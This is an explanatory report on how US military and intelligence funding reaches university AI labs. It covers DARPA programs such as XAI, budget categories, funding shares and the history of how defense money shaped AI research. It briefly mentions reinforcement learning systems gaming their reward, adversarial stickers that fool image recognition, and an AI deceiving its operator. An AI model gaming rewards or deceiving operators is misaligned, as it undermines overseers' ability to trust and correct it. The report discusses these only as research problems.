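# How defense research funding shapes academic work on AI safety and alignment

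## What is defense research funding, and how does it reach a university AI lab?

Defense research funding is money that a country's military and intelligence agencies spend on science and engineering. Most of it pays for building, testing and upgrading equipment. A small part pays university professors and their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to study questions that may have no military use for years, if ever. Some of those professors work on what people loosely call AI safety, which means making AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable.

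The largest funder of this kind is the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*, from the US government's science statistics office (NCSES), reports that the DoD accounted for $97.9 billion, or 50%, of the $194.2 billion that federal agencies committed to research and development in fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). Critics of military funding often cite an older figure. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024), a study of DoD calls for proposals, gives 41.2% for 2022. That matches, within rounding, the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (2022), which counted what Congress appropriated rather than what agencies committed. By the NCSES count, the share was 38% in 2022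 and rose about twelve points in two years, partly because pandemic spending ended and health research funding fell by a third.

### The agencies

The US government created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. DARPA pays companies, universities and other laboratories to carry out high-risk research programs that run for a fixed period. It is part of the DoD, but it serves none of the military services directly and can take risks that they would not, according to *The DARPA Model*, a collection of essays on the agency. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, estimated at a think-tank event in 2024 that about 70% of the agency's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form (CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, transcript).

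The Army, Navy and Air Force also have their own research funders: the Army Research Office, which is part of the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). They get less attention than DARPA, but together the services have more money for basic science. The University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026) lists fiscal 2027 requests for basic research of $525 million for the Navy, $396 million for the Army and $387 million for the Air Force. DARPA's basic research request is $388 million, less than a third of the services' total. Most of DARPA's budget goes to later stages of work.

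The intelligence agencies have a counterpart to DARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). It runs programs in much the same way but reports to the Director of National Intelligence, not the DoD.

### The budget categories

The DoD sorts its research, development, test and evaluation budget by how close the work is to use, with codes from 6.1 to 6.8. Basic research (6.1) is study without a specific application in mind. Applied research (6.2) is the search for ways to meet an identified need. Advanced technology development (6.3) covers building and integrating hardware and software for field trials. Codes 6.4 and 6.5 cover prototypes and the development of particular systems, 6.6 covers management and test facilities, 6.7 covers upgrades to systems already in the field or approved for production, and 6.8 covers software pilot programs. According to the Congressional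 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), code 6.7 accounted for 37% of the main research accounts in fiscal 2025, compared with 13% for 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 combined.

Most university work falls under 6.1 and 6.2. Widder and colleagues put these categories at under 10% of the DoD's 2022 research and development money. The current share is lower, according to figures in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

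| Fiscal year | Basic (6.1) | Applied (6.2) | Whole research and development budget | Share of 6.1 and 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $2.68 billion | $6.23 billion | $143.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 2026, total | $2.40 billion | $7.94 billion | $210.4 billion | 4.9% |
| 2027, request | $2.14 billion | $6.09 billion | $343.7 billion | 2.4% |

The falling percentage overstates the cuts to laboratories. One-off money, much of it for missile defense and prototypes, has enlarged the whole budget, which would shrink the research share even if research funding stayed the same. But basic research funding also falls in dollars, by a fifth from 2025 to the 2027 request. In fiscal 2026, the Army had separate budget lines for basic, applied and advanced work on AI and machine learning, worth about $68 million together. The 2027 request includes no money for any of the three. The Army may have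 moved the work to other lines, but the budget table doesn't include a reason for the change.

DoD basic research (6.1) funding matters a good deal to universities, though it is small compared with the cost of aircraft and missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that universities received $1.56 billion of it in fiscal 2022, nearly half of the total. The DoD also supplied 46% of federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences.

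The main civilian alternative in computer science is the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose funding is less secure than it was. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) notes that the administration asked for a 54.7% cut to NSF and a 9% cut to defense basic research for fiscal 2027. Congress may not agree. It received a similar request for fiscal 2026 and cut NSF by 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

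### The life of a DARPA program

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program is a good example because its subject is close to AI safety and its planning documents are public. According to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency conceived the program in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021.

A DARPA program begins with a program manager, who designs it, chooses the teams and oversees their work. Managers often come from universities or companies and typically stay less than five years. Joshua Elliott, who held the job from 2017 to 2023, described it in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. Candidates pitch a program at their job interview, but Elliott estimates that about nine in ten end up running a modified version of it or something else entirely. Once hired, the manager pitches to DARPA's leadership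 and has to answer eight questions named after George Heilmeier, a director in the 1970s. They include what the program is trying to do, explained without jargon, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost, and what the mid-term and final "exams" would be. The manager therefore has to think about how to measure success before any research team joins.

If the leadership agrees, the manager has a budget and publishes a solicitation, a public call for proposals. DARPA usually issues a "broad agency announcement". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) outlined one such program at a briefing for prospective bidders in August 2016. Eight to twelve teams would build AI systems that could explain their decisions, with each team receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million per year. Each team needed a group in machine learning and a group in human-computer interaction, from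 universities, companies or both. Another team, probably from a university, would review psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computer model.

Before writing a full proposal, researchers often send DARPA a short version of the idea, called a white paper or executive summary, so that staff can give an early opinion. DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, an archived page, tells researchers to email a suitable program manager before that. The manager later chooses which full proposals to fund within the budget and takes the list to the office's leaders for approval. No panel of outside academics appears in Elliott's account.

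A university then usually signs a cooperative agreement, which DARPA (2025) prefers to an ordinary grant. A cooperative agreement differs legally from a grant because the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. The university passes the money to the professor's group, where much of it pays doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. In some projects, a company holds the main award and the university is its subcontractor.

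XAI had two phases. In Phase 1, from spring 2017 to late 2018, the teams could demonstrate their systems on test problems of their own choosing, within two areas that DARPA had set. One was helping an analyst find items of interest in large collections of images, video and text. The other was helping an operator direct autonomous vehicles, such as drones, through simulated missions. During this phase, a separate evaluator developed common test problems. In Phase 2, which ran to 2021, every team building an explainable system had to use those common problems. The evaluator also tested existing machine learning methods as a baseline.

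Gunning planned to score the explanations on more than whether people liked them. Evaluators would also check whether users could predict what the system would do next, whether the explanation improved their decisions, and whether they came to trust the system when they should. Spotting and correcting the system's errors counted as "extra credit". One funded team later reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that finding reasonable quantitative measures was one of the main difficulties of the user studies.

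Between evaluations, the manager follows the teams' work closely. Elliott described kickoff meetings lasting several days, gatherings of up to 200 people every six months, working-group calls five times a week and day-long visits to individual teams. Managers can also change a program's direction partway through. In one of Elliott's programs, teams had spent four years and $10–12 million on older language-processing methods when large language models, the technology behind chatbots, arrived. Elliott replaced most of the older system with one of the new models, which worked as well or better on the first try.

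At the end of a phase, DARPA may "down-select", continuing some teams and dropping others based on their results, the money available and the program's goals. If a university loses its place early, DARPA may keep paying its doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters while the university looks for other support. Programs are not automatically renewed when they end. *The DARPA Model* describes "multigenerational" lines of work, in which a promising program leads to a new one with its own goals, but professors normally have to compete again to join the new program.

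### Other kinds of award

Most defense money for academics comes with less supervision than this. A single-investigator grant from ONR supports one professor and perhaps a student or two. The professor sends a white paper to an ONR program officer and, if the response is encouraging, submits a proposal. ONR still sets the direction. For example, Widder and colleagues quote a call for basic and applied AI research "for future naval applications". Within that direction, the professor usually pursues their own project, without rival teams working on the same test.

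DARPA also has a single-investigator award, and its terms are public. Under DARPA's *Young Faculty Award (YFA) 2026* (2025), a junior professor proposes work on one topic from a list and can receive up to $500,000 over two years, with a possible third year at up to another $500,000. For the first two years, that is up to $250,000 a year, between an eighth and a third of what Gunning expected to pay each XAI team a decade earlier. A program manager mentors the professor. DARPA says the award is meant to bring in researchers new to the agency and to develop a generation of them "focused on national security issues".

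The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) funds larger teams from several universities and fields to do basic research on topics that the DoD chooses each year. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship goes to individual professors and is the closest to unrestricted funding. In its 2024 call, the DoD asked for ambitious "blue sky" research, but Widder and colleagues point out that the call also required a link to long-term national security needs and listed training students for the defense workforce among its aims.

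At NSF, researchers mostly choose their own questions, outside scientists review the proposals, and the agency has no military user in mind. Its officers rarely tell a grant holder to change methods in the second year. Turek said DARPA would be unlikely to "behave like NSF" even when it wanted to start a new research community. It would instead begin with a gap in what the DoD can do or understand, build a program around particular problems, and fund people to solve them.

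### The research fields

Defense funding supports several kinds of AI research, including work on adversarial robustness, which is an AI system's ability to perform as intended while someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Turek's example was a sticker printed with a computed pattern that makes an image recognition system mistake a tank for a school bus. Researchers devise such attacks and look for defenses against them.

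Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. It suits tasks that require many decisions in a row, such as flying a drone through a mission. One safety problem is that the system may earn the reward in a way its designers never wanted.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI system and why it behaves as it does. This is difficult because a modern neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers set by training, not by a person. "Explainable AI", DARPA's term, overlaps with interpretability but emphasizes explanations that an ordinary user can act on.

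Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. People disagree about whose intentions or values should count, and that question is at least as hard when the user is an army.

Trustworthy AI is a looser label, common in government documents, for systems that people have good reason to rely on. Turek described it as "AI that we can bet our lives on". The label usually covers robustness, explanation and testing.

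Defense money could shape these fields in three ways. It can affect which questions researchers choose, because a professor with students to pay has a reason to study what agencies will fund. The terms of an award can limit what the group publishes and who may join it, although DARPA's *Structured for innovation* states that awards for "fundamental research" carry no such restrictions. A funder's tests can also influence what researchers mean by "safe". In XAI, a good explanation was one that helped an analyst or a drone operator do the job. A researcher worried that a system might be deceiving its operator would want a different test.

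## How much of academic AI safety research do militaries pay for?

The DoD pays for about 29% of computing research at US universities. This is the most reliable figure available to start from, but it covers far more than AI safety. The military share of AI safety research could be well above or below 29%, depending on which papers count as safety research and what counts as paying for them.

### DoD spending on AI

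For fiscal 2024, the DoD requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation, according to Widder and colleagues. The much larger figures in later requests measure other things. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports a request of $13.4 billion for fiscal 2026, the first year in which autonomy had its own budget category. That included $9.4 billion for drones and other remotely operated aircraft.

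The fiscal 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. About $46 billion of that is for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The request for science and technology across all fields is $25.7 billion, so most of the $58.5 billion can't be research in the usual sense. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion under an even broader heading, "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Comparing any of these figures with the $1.8 billion would not show how fast AI research funding has grown.

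NCSES's *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation* shows that the DoD committed $140.9 billion in fiscal 2025, of which $5.5 billion, or 4%, went to universities. Their share was larger for early-stage work, at 45% of basic research money and 17% of applied. Universities received 23% of DARPA's basic and applied research money, or $485 million, while businesses received 59%, despite DARPA's reputation for funding academics.

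### The money that reaches universities

NCSES also asks universities how much they spent on R&D and who funded it. Universities reported spending $10.2 billion from DoD in fiscal 2024, according to *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (NCSES, 2026). That was up from $4.9 billion in 2014, when they spent slightly more from NSF. The next table combines that report with NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* to show who funded research in computer and information sciences.

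| Payer, fiscal 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DoD | $1,151 million | 29% |
| NSF | $910 million | 23% |
| Other federal agencies | $536 million | 14% |
| Universities' own funds | $857 million | 22% |
| Businesses | $188 million | 5% |
| Nonprofit organizations | $110 million | 3% |
| State and local governments | $96 million | 2% |
| All other sources | $108 million | 3% |

The DoD provides 44% of the federal money, but that share depends on which fields are counted. A good deal of robotics and machine learning research happens in electrical engineering departments, where the DoD paid for another $1.94 billion of research. Including electrical engineering raises the DoD's share of federal money to 53%.

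Universities reported spending $9.0 billion of DoD money in fiscal 2023. The DoD's own records show a smaller total, $5.8 billion committed to universities for science and engineering that year, according to NCSES figures cited by Site Selection, a business magazine. Subcontracting may explain part of the gap. When a university works as a company's subcontractor, the DoD records a payment to the company, but the university can still trace the money to the DoD. A count of only direct grants to professors would omit this money.

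### Dependence at particular universities

At some universities, the military pays for a large part of all research. The NCSES surveys imply that the DoD paid for 60% of research spending at Georgia Tech in fiscal 2024, 44% at Johns Hopkins and 30% at Penn State. The share was 6% at Stanford and 4% at the University of Michigan.

The three high figures are high because each of those universities runs a university affiliated research center. NCSES defines such a center as an organization that the DoD sets up within a university to maintain essential engineering and research capabilities over the long term. The one at Johns Hopkins, the Applied Physics Laboratory, accounts for $2.55 billion of the university's $4.13 billion in research spending. A professor in the computer science department may never receive any of that money.

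Critics most often cite Carnegie Mellon University, but reported figures for its DoD funding vary widely. Widder and colleagues cite a 2023 university presentation that put the DoD's share of research funding at 42%. PublicSource, a Pittsburgh newsroom, reported nearly the same share for fiscal 2022, at almost $200 million out of $466 million. Yet NCSES lists only $107 million in DoD funding for fiscal 2024, including $60 million for computing.

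The Software Engineering Institute probably accounts for most of the difference. Carnegie Mellon runs it for the DoD as a federally funded research and development center, a type of laboratory that the NCSES university survey leaves out. PublicSource found that the university's largest DoD awards, worth over $1 billion, pay for the institute. It is one of two such DoD centers attached to universities, according to Carnegie Mellon's *SEI Secures 5-year Contract Renewal* (2025).

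The other is MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the effect there is larger. According to PublicSource, DoD has committed about $18 billion to MIT since fiscal 2008, or more than $1 billion a year, but according to NCSES, MIT spent $135 million of DoD money in fiscal 2024. The 42% figure may be right for Carnegie Mellon as an institution, but it probably overstates how much its academic departments depend on the military. They still depend on it a good deal, since only four universities reported more DoD money for computing.

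A university's computing total can also understate how much DoD money its computer scientists receive. The University of California, Berkeley reported $19,000 of DoD money under computing but $31.9 million under engineering, probably because its computer scientists share a department with its electrical engineers.

These totals are weak evidence of who paid for safety research in particular. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts AI safety articles by the authors' institutions. In its count for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon ranks first with 646 articles. Stanford has 445 and Georgia Tech 358, even though the DoD's share of research spending is ten times higher at Georgia Tech than at Stanford.

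### Funders named in AI papers

A more direct method is to read the acknowledgements, where authors name their funders. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, did this for 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database of academic publications, and separated companies from public and nonprofit bodies. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded 10% of the papers, and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The other 39% named no funder.

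That 51% includes military agencies, NSF, foreign research councils and charities, and the published shares don't separate them. Gnewuch and Ruas have released their list of funders, so someone could count the military ones. That count would be incomplete, because Scopus had no usable records for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and 53% of the machine learning papers named no funder.

Funding disclosure may be even less common in newer work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Only 15.3% had identifiable information on the funding agency and its country. Among papers with a known type of funder, 85.5% had government money, 29.3% company money and 10.3% foundation money. These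 shares add up to more than 100% because many papers had several funders.

Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract the funding information, and it may have missed some funders. In a check on a different item, the number of graphics chips used, human readers found the figure in 172 papers and the model found it in only 116.

*Contemporary Research Trends in Response Robotics* (2021) lists the main agencies that funded robotics publications from leading institutions between 1991 and 2020. ONR funded 112 publications, DARPA 75 and the Army Research Laboratory 44, compared with 98 for Australia's civilian research council. Military agencies were clearly major funders of robotics research, but their counts can't be added to get a military total because one paper may credit several agencies. The counts also don't show what share of AI safety research militaries fund.

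Even a complete set of acknowledgements would be hard to interpret, because a simple count of military grants would not separate general support for a laboratory from funding for a particular paper. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), a paper on testing whether an AI system's values match a person's, came out of two university laboratories. Its acknowledgements list NSF, ONR, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army Research Office. Most of these grants supported a laboratory's work in general, and only one, from the Army, is listed as funding this research specifically.

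A program searching for military funders could also misclassify Widder and colleagues' critique of military funding as military-funded research. Sireesh Gururaja, one of the paper's authors, acknowledges military funding that partly supports his work but "was not specifically associated with this project".

Other errors lower the count. Some defense work is never published, and researchers paid through military contracts may not acknowledge the funding in their papers. A larger sample wouldn't fix the problem, because it would also lack unpublished work and unacknowledged funding.

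### Companies, philanthropy and civilian agencies

The DoD gives US universities about six times as much money for computing research as businesses do, and about ten times as much as nonprofits do. If, for illustration, a tenth of the DoD's money went to AI safety, broadly defined, that would be $115 million, more than nonprofits gave US universities for all computing research.

The gap looks smaller when researchers count papers. In the study by Hao and colleagues, foundations appear in 10.3% of the papers with a known type of funder. Nonprofits supply 3% of university computing funding. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but counting papers gives a $50,000 grant the same weight as a $5 million one, which favors funders that make many small awards.

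University accounts also leave out much of the safety research that companies and philanthropists pay for, because AI companies employ their own safety researchers and philanthropists support independent research groups. The military share of funding is therefore probably smaller across the whole field of AI safety than within universities.

NSF is the only civilian public funder whose spending on university computing research is close to the DoD's, and its $910 million also covers every topic in the field. Government AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, give research grants too. Any such money from abroad would fall within the $108 million from "all other sources", so its role in US universities can only be small.

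The main philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Its call for proposals, *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 areas of technical safety research. One favored area is the study of inputs that make a language model break its developer's rules. In that area, the funder cares more about accidental misbehavior than about misbehavior provoked by an attacker. Many defense-funded projects on adversarial robustness start with an attacker, so they would fit this part of the call poorly. A database can list both kinds of work under "AI safety."

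### A narrow and a broad count

AI safety has no authoritative definition, as ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges. ETO chose a very broad one and trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit it. The model found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers, or 12%, as "safety and reliability" research. The two percentages don't conflict, because they describe different bodies of work.

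The military share of safety research can depend greatly on how safety is defined. In a hypothetical set of 200 university papers that fit a broad definition, only 40 fit a narrow one.

| Type of paper | Papers | Any military grant acknowledged | Military grant for this project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control of language models | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| Robustness, verification and safe robotics | 160 | 56 | 24 |
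| Total | 200 | 60 | 26 |

The share of papers that acknowledge a military grant ranges from 5% to 30%, depending on which papers and grants are counted. The narrow definition includes only the first row, where 4 of 40 papers acknowledge a military grant (10%). The broad definition includes all 200 papers, of which 60 do (30%). If only grants for the specific project count, the shares fall to 5% and 13% respectively.

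The example assumes that military money is more common in robustness and robotics than in work on aligning language models. That seems likely, given the DoD's interest in drones and in systems that withstand attack, but the funding counts described here don't test it. If the assumption is wrong, the narrow share could equal or exceed the broad one.

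## What did military funding do to AI research before 2010?

The history of AI offers evidence of what DoD money changed, which the DoD's share of a field's funding doesn't show. The DoD paid many of the same laboratories for decades while changing what it asked of them. Where research topics or methods changed soon after those requirements did, the money is a plausible cause, though other things usually changed too.

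### Open-ended support in the 1960s

The military funded some of the earliest AI research, but the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field ran on a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid for their own researchers, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their work there, including the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. The Air Force had paid for nearly all of this work through the RAND Corporation, a think tank. In 1957, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at MIT under a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

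Military funding for AI research increased greatly after ARPA (now DARPA) set up its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. Under J.C.R. Licklider and his successors, the office built up large AI groups at MIT, Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Project MAC, an MIT project on sharing one computer among many users, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. Allen Newell later recalled that such support "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

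Licklider justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, which officers use to direct their forces. But the office's categories, such as problem solving and pattern recognition, were so broad that McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could treat their research as free of any immediate application. The National Research Council credits ARPA with turning AI into an academic discipline, but also found that it created a two-tier field with the four favored institutions at the top. The Council's account draws partly on interviews with leaders of AI research centers, who had reason to view the period favorably.

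### The demand for military relevance

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the DoD from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This restriction, Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), is known as the Mansfield Amendment. Senator Mike Mansfield objected to how much universities relied on the military. Physics Today reported his calculation that the DoD would spend $311 million on university-style basic research in fiscal 1970, compared with NSF's $277 million.

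The law's direct effects were small, and for ARPA they were close to zero. *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, including studies of tooth decay and algebraic topology. The disqualified projects that had fiscal 1970 funding accounted for $8.8 million, about 2% of that year's research funds. ARPA interpreted the law more broadly than the services and disqualified nothing. The auditors questioned some of its choices, such as a $9.6 million project on computer tools for behavioral science, which seemed to them a better fit for NSF.

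An Air Force official told Physics Today that budget problems were the real cause of the Air Force's research cuts, and that Section 203 mainly determined where they fell. Congress then weakened the rule for fiscal 1971. Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* reports that the Secretary of Defense now only had to judge that a project had a "potential" military relationship. Mansfield thought the weaker rule was worse than no rule, because it let the DoD alone decide which research was useful to it.

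AI research nevertheless came under closer scrutiny because Lawrence Roberts, who took over the ARPA office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but ARPA now wanted interim reports and more tangible results, and managers had to justify the work by its military use. In a 1973 report for a British research council, the mathematician James Lighthill was skeptical of AI and especially harsh about robotics. A DoD panel raised some of the same questions, and ARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, which had built a robot called Shakey.

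It's hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. The National Research Council gives weight to both Mansfield and Lighthill, but Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later ran the DARPA office, said of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country".

### Strategic Computing

In 1983, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. It chose three applications: an AI assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. DARPA hoped these applications would interest the armed services in AI, but each also required fundamental advances in vision, speech or expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). About 60% of the money was for industry.

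The National Research Council's figures, which include Strategic Computing, show how federal funding for AI research changed.

| Type of research and funder | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, DARPA | $21.6 million | $36 million |
| Basic, rest of DoD | $10.5 million | $15 million |
| Basic, other agencies | $12 million | $35 million |
| Applied, DARPA | $56 million | $151 million |
| Applied, rest of DoD | $0.5 million | $27 million |
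| Applied, other agencies | $5 million | $10 million |
| Total | $105.6 million | $274 million |

The DoD supplied 84% of the total in both years. Applied research grew from 58% to 69% of the total. Basic research funding rose by two-thirds, so DARPA did not cut it to pay for the applied work. Strategic Computing was not the only cause of the shift, since the applied share of the rest of the federal AI budget also rose, from 22% to 46%.

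The program's contractors struggled to meet its well-publicized milestones, either because the AI didn't work well enough or because they couldn't fit it into larger systems. Firms selling specialized AI computers collapsed as cheaper workstations improved, and buyers began to doubt expert systems. The emphasis in high-performance computing moved from AI to problems such as weather modeling. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's annual basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million to $22 million.

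DARPA also commissioned the program's main history, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). According to its preface, the second contract required approval before publication. A new office director, Howard Frank, then decided that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. DARPA withdrew its money, and Roland finished the book without it. This makes the book's judgments more credible, although Roland never got complete access to DARPA's records.

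### Shared tests and common scores

DARPA's speech research had a more lasting effect on how academics work. In 1971, Roberts began a five-year program, at $3 million a year, to build systems that could understand continuous speech. An advisory board set a goal of a 1,000-word vocabulary, a tenth of what Roberts wanted. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to meeting the program's goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had specified the tests in detail at the start, so DARPA managers and researchers argued about whether the program had succeeded. DARPA canceled the planned follow-on.

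When DARPA returned to speech on a large scale in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand. The method became known as the common task framework. Every team works on the same task with the same training data. The organizers hold back some examples, so that nobody can adjust a system to fit the answers, and they score every team's output with the same formula. In speech recognition, this is usually the word error rate:

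WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it missed, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a system gets six words wrong, misses three and adds one in a 100-word passage, its error rate is 10%.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) names Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA as the main figures behind the framework. DARPA had a practical reason to want it, since funding cuts and disappointed expectations had left its staff needing a way to tell whether AI was making any progress, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Researchers benefited too. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites an account by the language researcher Kenneth Church, who pointed out that easy, frequent scoring allowed "hill climbing", in which a team could make a small change, run the test again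 and keep whatever helped.

DARPA held the evaluations every year with the National Bureau of Standards. Groups that were not DARPA contractors also took part, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, so the evaluations influenced researchers DARPA did not fund. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, but that the evaluations may also have narrowed the range of approaches.

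The 1970s program had been looser and allowed at least one unusual approach. James and Janet Baker, then doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon, treated speech as a purely statistical problem, while most of their colleagues were giving computers rules of English and information about the speaker. The Bakers' system soon began to outperform its competitors, and similar statistical methods later dominated the field.

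### From patient money to metrics

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Senior academics remembered a small community, concentrated at a few US institutions and funded by "patient money" from DARPA that required no deliverables. Researchers built toy demonstrations, and colleagues were impressed if no machine had done the same before. Everyone knew everyone, so people relied on reputation for much of what they now judge by scores.

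Many interviewees dated the rise of benchmarks (shared datasets with a standard score) to the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade or more after the speech evaluations began. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences labeled with their grammatical structure, came out in 1993 and gave researchers a score to improve. DARPA then made such scores a condition of funding. One interviewee described the agency's attitude under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001, as "show me the metrics. We're going to run these metrics every year."

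The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this was good for the field. Some regretted that funders had dropped ideas that didn't score well immediately, including neural networks, which stayed out of favor until about 2011. Others said that comparing results brought people together and helped the field abandon elegant methods that performed poorly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks later helped deep learning, which uses large neural networks, crowd out other methods.

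The interviews are good evidence that the culture changed but weaker evidence that DARPA changed it. Gururaja and colleagues attribute benchmark culture mainly to the move from hand-written rules to statistical methods, and some of their interviewees thought the field had become too large to rely on personal trust. The same person supplied both the phrase "patient money" and the description of DARPA under Tether. "Patient money" also fits the 1960s better than the 1970s, when DARPA was already asking for interim reports and running a speech program with a five-year target. Most interviewees worked in North America. All had succeeded in the field, so the study can't show how many people left because their kind of work no longer scored well. Two of the study's five authors, Gururaja and Widder, later co-wrote the critique of DoD calls for proposals.

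### The dispute over physics

Historians have argued over a similar question about American physics. The military supplied 96% of funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in *Physics in the 20th Century* (Kaiser, 2020). As Wang summarizes in *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, Forman argued in 1987 that physicists doing basic research with this money had only "the illusion of autonomy", and that American society used them far more than they used it. Forman also described military funding's effects as "distorting", a word historians were still disputing decades later, according to an essay in the online magazine Berfrois.

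In *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), Daniel Kevles took a very different view. He described a physics that flourished and became more diverse with defense money, in particle physics as well as in the electronics the military needed. According to Wang, Kevles thought most physicists welcomed the change. The word "distorting" also implies an undistorted physics to compare with, and it's not clear what that would be. A field paid for by companies or foundations would have reflected their interests instead.

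Forman's view gains support when researchers' topics follow the funder's needs, especially when the topics change because the needs do. Physics Today's *Cold war science* describes one such case, found by the historian Benjamin Wilson, in which the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics. Wang's main example better fits Kevles's view, which gains support when scientists get money for what they already wanted to do. In 1957, Stanford physicists asked the government for a two-mile particle accelerator and offered little justification beyond its value to high-energy physics. President Eisenhower endorsed it two years later.

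AI in the 1960s looks more like physics as Kevles describes it. The researchers had their agenda before ARPA arrived, and ARPA paid them to pursue it on a larger scale. They felt free, but they would have felt the same if their autonomy had been an illusion. Changes in the funding terms are better evidence, and they partly support Forman. Robotics lost funding in the 1970s when the agency wanted clearer military uses, and applied work grew faster than basic work in the 1980s. But DARPA's basic AI funding grew too, and the Air Force supported early work on reinforcement learning, so the field did not simply narrow. Widder and colleagues prefer the term "mutual enlistment" for more recent calls for proposals, since researchers and agencies each draw the other into their plans.

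Shared tests are the strongest evidence in AI for Forman's side, though they changed how researchers proved progress more than which subjects they studied. The tests might have spread without DARPA, since IBM was developing the same framework, but the idea alone had not been enough. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes that Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on recognizing handwritten characters. They became the norm in AI only after DARPA, which had the money and authority to make other researchers follow, adopted them in the late 1980s.

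## How does a call for proposals steer what researchers study?

A call for proposals can influence research before the DoD pays anyone, because researchers use it to decide what to propose. Showing this influence requires knowing what the DoD asks for and what researchers would have studied otherwise. Public documents are good evidence of what the DoD asks for, but the evidence on how researchers respond is weaker and comes mostly from health and energy research, not AI.

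### What the DoD asks for

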